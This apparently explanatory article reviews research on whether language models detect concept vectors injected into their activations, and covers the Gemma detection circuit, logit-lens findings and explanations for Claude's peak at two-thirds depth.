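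Derek Shiller of Eleos AI, an organization that studies AI welfare, repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of models for his December 2026 review. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. He also examines a complication: models may deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves, regardless of what they can detect. He does not rule out introspection in the leading closed models, but argues that researchers with access to those models now need to show that they differ from the open ones.

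## What happens in the layers after the injection

The injection layer is where the researcher adds the concept vector. Later layers detect the change, and layers after those turn it into a "yes" or "no". Claude's curve shows only which injection layer works best, so a peak at two thirds depth doesn't mean that Claude notices the concept at that depth.

Until the model has written something, its activations up to the injection layer are the same as in a trial without an injection. So only the layers after it can detect the injection, and there are fewer of these when the injection is later.

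### Lindsey's conjecture

Lindsey suggests that the model may have an anomaly detector, a mechanism that becomes active when activations differ from what is normal in the context. It might use the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately. (The other part, attention, moves information between tokens.) In the simplest version, each neuron watches one direction:

n = max(0, w · (h − b) − t)

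Here h is the residual stream, b is its normal value, w is the direction and t is a threshold. The neuron stays at zero until h moves far enough from b in the direction w. The formula is an illustration, not Lindsey's. He points out that a fixed b would not be enough, because the normal value depends on the prompt. The detector may also cover only some directions, since Claude detects some concepts more easily than others. It must have developed for another purpose, because models never encounter concept injection in training.

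He proposes different mechanisms for his other experiments. To tell thoughts from text, the model may use attention heads in early layers to retrieve the text and heads in later layers to retrieve the injected concept. Both kinds of information could also be in the same layers but in different directions. Judging a prefilled word worked best when the concept was injected at an earlier layer, and for this the model may use heads that compare the word with what it had been about to say.

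Lindsey acknowledges that all of this is speculation. He looked for the simplest mechanisms that could produce his results, and notes that many others are compatible with them. The results give no evidence of a general system that tracks the model's thoughts and can answer any question about them.

### How Gemma detects an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examines the mechanism directly in Gemma3-27B. Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, with 100 trials for each. Gemma reported a thought in 38% of trials on average, with rates ranging from 0% for silk to 100% for garlic. It detected 55 concepts in at least 90% of trials and never detected 63 others. This fits Lindsey's suggestion that a detector may cover only some directions.

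The researchers then disabled one component at a time. Disabling the attention part of any single layer made little difference. The MLP at layer 45 (73% depth) mattered most. Replacing its output with its average from trials without an injection reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. The researchers also copied each component's activations from injected trials into trials without an injection, and only copying those of the layer 45 MLP significantly increased reports of an injected thought.

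Gemma kept about three fifths of its detections without layer 45's response to the injection. Macar and colleagues' conclusion that MLPs at about 70% depth are "causally necessary and sufficient for detection" is therefore too strong for layer 45 alone.

To find out what the MLPs compute, the researchers used transcoders, which split an MLP's computation into many features that each tend to respond to a recognizable kind of text. They found that two groups of features mattered.

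"Gate" features push the model towards "No". The most important one, in layer 45, normally responds to text just before an emphatic "no", as in "say no" or "oh no". It is most active when nothing has been injected and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger. It also becomes less active as a reversed concept vector gets stronger, which may be why reversed vectors also worked on Claude.

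"Evidence carrier" features become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, each contributing only a little, and they are most common in layer 38, right after the injection. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to more general properties of text, such as interjections.

The proposed sequence has four steps:

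1. The researcher adds the concept vector at layer 37.
2. Evidence carriers respond, mostly in the next few layers.
3. Together they suppress the gates, which are in layers 45 to 61.
4. With the gates suppressed, the model no longer defaults to "No" and can report a thought.

Macar and colleagues tested this by resetting features in injected trials to their values without an injection, or by copying feature values from injected trials into trials without an injection. They also measured how often Gemma named the concept when its answer already began with a claim that it had detected a thought.

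| Intervention | Detection | Naming the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Reset up to 200 gates | Fell from 39.5% to 10.1% | Fell from 57.7% to 46.2% |
| Copy gates into trials without an injection | Rose to at most 25.1% | Not reported |
| Reset about 441,000 evidence carriers | Fell from 38.6% to 13.8% | Fell from 57.7% to 38.3% |
| Copy evidence carriers into trials without an injection | Rose to about 10.5% | Not reported |

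The proposed sequence predicts the fall in detection, because resetting the gates restores their normal push towards "No". The researchers also found support for the link between the two groups. When they reset the evidence carriers, the main gate's activity roughly doubled, even for "monuments", a concept Gemma never detected. For concepts like this one, the carriers seem to suppress the gate too weakly to change the answer.

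By contrast, resetting the 200 features that push most strongly towards "Yes" had no meaningful effect. In Gemma, an injection evidently works more by weakening the push towards "No" than by strengthening the push towards "Yes". But the gates also respond to "no" in ordinary text, so suppressing them might affect answers to other questions too, and the circuit alone does not show that the model recognizes its own state.

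### Why layer 45 does not confirm Claude's peak

Claude's two-thirds figure is the depth of an injection layer, so it should be compared with Gemma's layer 37, where the concept was injected, at 60% depth. The 70% figure is the depth of layer 45, where an MLP helps to decide Gemma's answer. If Claude works in a similar way, which nobody has shown, its key layers for detection should come after the two-thirds point.

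When Macar and colleagues moved the injection by eight layers, to layer 29, the MLP at layer 45 still had the largest effect on detection.

### Separate mechanisms for naming the concept

Resetting the gates removed about three quarters of Gemma's detections but only a fifth of its correct identifications, so it appears to name concepts largely by other means. Detection peaks when the concept is injected in the middle layers, while identification, measured with the claim of detection already written, keeps improving towards the late layers.

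This second result is weaker evidence about where Gemma identifies a concept, because a late injection can directly push the model towards saying the word. The mechanisms are also not fully separate, since resetting the evidence carriers removed a third of the correct identifications.

### A "yes" that fades before the answer

Researchers can also study these later layers with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used it on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. They injected a concept at layers 21 to 42 during an earlier turn of the conversation, then stopped and asked the model whether they had injected a concept.

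A signal favoring "yes" appeared only around layer 48 (75% depth). The gap between trials with and without an injection was largest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. That probability then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. With the basic prompt, it ended at 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document about how a model might introspect, it ended at 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

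Information about which concept was injected followed a similar course, peaking at layers 61 and 62 and then declining. The signals also weakened in the final layers of two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They looked only at trials where the model coherently answered "no". In the middle layers after the injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but late layers suppressed it. On simple unrelated questions whose answer was no, injection lowered the ratio, so a general push towards "yes" does not explain the result.

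An increase of this size can still leave "yes" unlikely. If the ratio starts at 1 to 100,000, multiplying it by 1,000 gives only 1 to 100. The logit lens is also less reliable in earlier layers, where the model represents words differently than it does at the end. The signal therefore becomes readable by this method at layer 48, but the model may have registered the injection earlier.

The late decline resembles what Gemma's gates do, but no one has shown that the same mechanism causes it. A model can answer "no" even when the injection affected how it processed the question. Claude's low scores at some injection layers could likewise reflect a signal that arises but does not reach the answer.

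A model can also become more likely to report an injected thought without any change in the best layer for injection. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, added at layer 29 in every trial, that raised Gemma's detection rate on new concepts by 75 percentage points with no false positives. It improved detection even for concepts injected after layer 29, and the pattern across injection layers stayed broadly the same. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes Gemma more assertive in reporting what it can already detect.

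### Which layers hold concepts that Claude can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the full paper behind Anthropic's July summary, offers some evidence from Claude itself, though mostly from Sonnet 4.5 rather than Opus 4.1. The J-space, the set of patterns linked to words that Claude can report, has readable content from about 38% of the way through the model's layers. From there to about 92%, it holds abstract concepts that persist from one token to the next. In the last layers, it mainly represents the word that Claude is about to write.

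The researchers also ran a version of the injected-thought experiment in which they made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but injecting it led Claude to name the concept far more often than injecting the remainder did, even when they injected the remainder several times more strongly.

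In this test, however, Claude's answer already included the claim that it had detected a thought, so the result is about identifying the thought rather than detecting it. In another experiment, Claude could still tell that a Spanish passage contained a French sentence after the researchers had replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Detecting an injected concept may not depend on the J-space either if it works like noticing an out-of-place sentence, but that similarity is only a guess.

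The point two thirds of the way through the network lies well inside the band from 38% to 92% depth. This is consistent with poor results from very early and very late injections, but a band that covers more than half of the network is no reason to expect a sharp peak at one point.

### Four explanations for the peak

**Concepts may be most abstract there.** A vector from an early layer might represent the word "bread" and its grammar more than the idea of bread, while one from a late layer might mostly represent an intention to write the word. The J-space results broadly support this. But the prefill experiment failed at the two-thirds layer with the same vectors, which suggests that good vectors are not enough. In Gemma, how strongly a concept vector pointed to its own word only moderately predicted detection (a rank correlation of 0.37). However, this comparison was among concepts at a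 single layer, so it is weak evidence about differences between layers.

**Enough layers must remain to process the injection.** Gemma's circuit makes this plausible, because a concept injected after layer 45 cannot affect the MLP that mattered most, although it can still affect later gates. When a concept is injected at a late layer, Claude sometimes mentions it without recognizing an injected thought, which also fits. The workspace paper tested two-step reasoning, such as working out that an animal is a spider and then how many legs it has. Replacing the intermediate idea took effect about 17% earlier in the network than replacing the answer. Detection may need a similar number of layers after the injection.

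Having too few layers left after the injection could explain why Claude does worse past the peak, but not why it does worse before the peak, since an earlier injection leaves more layers. Claude may do worse with earlier injections because early vectors are less abstract, or because the layers in between change the injected pattern before the relevant mechanism can use it.

**The same strength may disturb some layers more than others.** The relative size of the disturbance is

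r = strength × |v| / |h|

where |v| is the length of the concept vector and |h| is the length of the residual stream. If these lengths are 10 and 100 at one layer, strength 2 gives a disturbance of 20%. If they are 30 and 200 at another, it gives 30%. Lindsey's main curve keeps the strength fixed but not r, so part of the peak could come from this difference.

The layers also differ in how well they tolerate a disturbance. Lederman and Mahowald found that coherence dropped most sharply at layers 65 to 75 in Qwen and 50 to 60 in Llama, rather than steadily with depth. The size of the disturbance alone cannot explain detection, though. Claude rarely detected random vectors of the same length as a strong concept injection, and in Gemma a concept vector's length hardly predicted whether the model would detect it. Size could still affect how detection varies across layers, which researchers could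 test by repeating the sweep with the same r at every layer.

The joint score may peak at a layer that is best for neither detection nor identification. It requires both, and their best layers can differ, as they do in Qwen. The invented figures below show how this can produce a peak at two thirds depth.

| Injection depth | Detection | Correct identification among detections | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
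| 30% | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 16% | 8% |
| 67% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| 95% | 5% | 80% | 4% |

Results from Gemma support this explanation. Concepts that it detected more often were also easier for it to identify, but only when injected in the middle-to-late layers. This correlation raises the joint score. Suppose a model detects half of the concepts 80% of the time, correctly identifies them in 80% of those cases, and never detects the rest. Its joint score is 32%. If it detected every concept 40% of the time and correctly identified it in 40% of those cases, the score would be 16%.

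The shared peak in Claude's thought-versus-text experiment is some evidence against this explanation, because that task did not require detection. But that experiment also used a joint score, which required success on both versions of the prompt. Lindsey's grader recorded separately whether each answer claimed to notice a thought and whether it named the right concept, so Anthropic could compare Claude's detection curve with its joint score without running new trials.

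### Recording at one layer and injecting at another

The first two explanations are hard to separate because Lindsey recorded and injected each vector at the same layer. A better test would record the vector at layer i and inject it at layer j, for every pair of layers:

h′(j) = h(j) + strength × v(i)

The results would form a grid, with Lindsey's sweep along its diagonal. The expected patterns differ:

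| What matters most | Expected result |
|---|---|
| How abstractly a layer represents concepts | Vectors from certain layers work best wherever the researcher injects them |
| How many layers remain | Certain injection layers work best wherever the vector comes from |
| Whether the vector suits the layer that receives it | Only pairs on or near the diagonal work |

The last pattern would be hard to interpret. The direction for a concept can change considerably between layers, so a vector from 40% depth may mean little at 70%, however abstract it was at its original layer. Researchers could first check that each transferred vector still makes the model talk about the concept. They could also translate the vectors between layers, for example with a linear map fitted to the model's activations on ordinary text.

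To deal with the other two explanations, the test should keep the relative size of the disturbance constant and score detection and identification separately. It should also stop the injection before the answer begins. Ten layers give 100 pairs, so running 50 trials per pair would require 5,000 trials at one strength.

Anyone with enough computing power could run this test on Gemma. Judging by the circuit, detection should fall when the injection moves past layer 45, even if the vector comes from layer 37.
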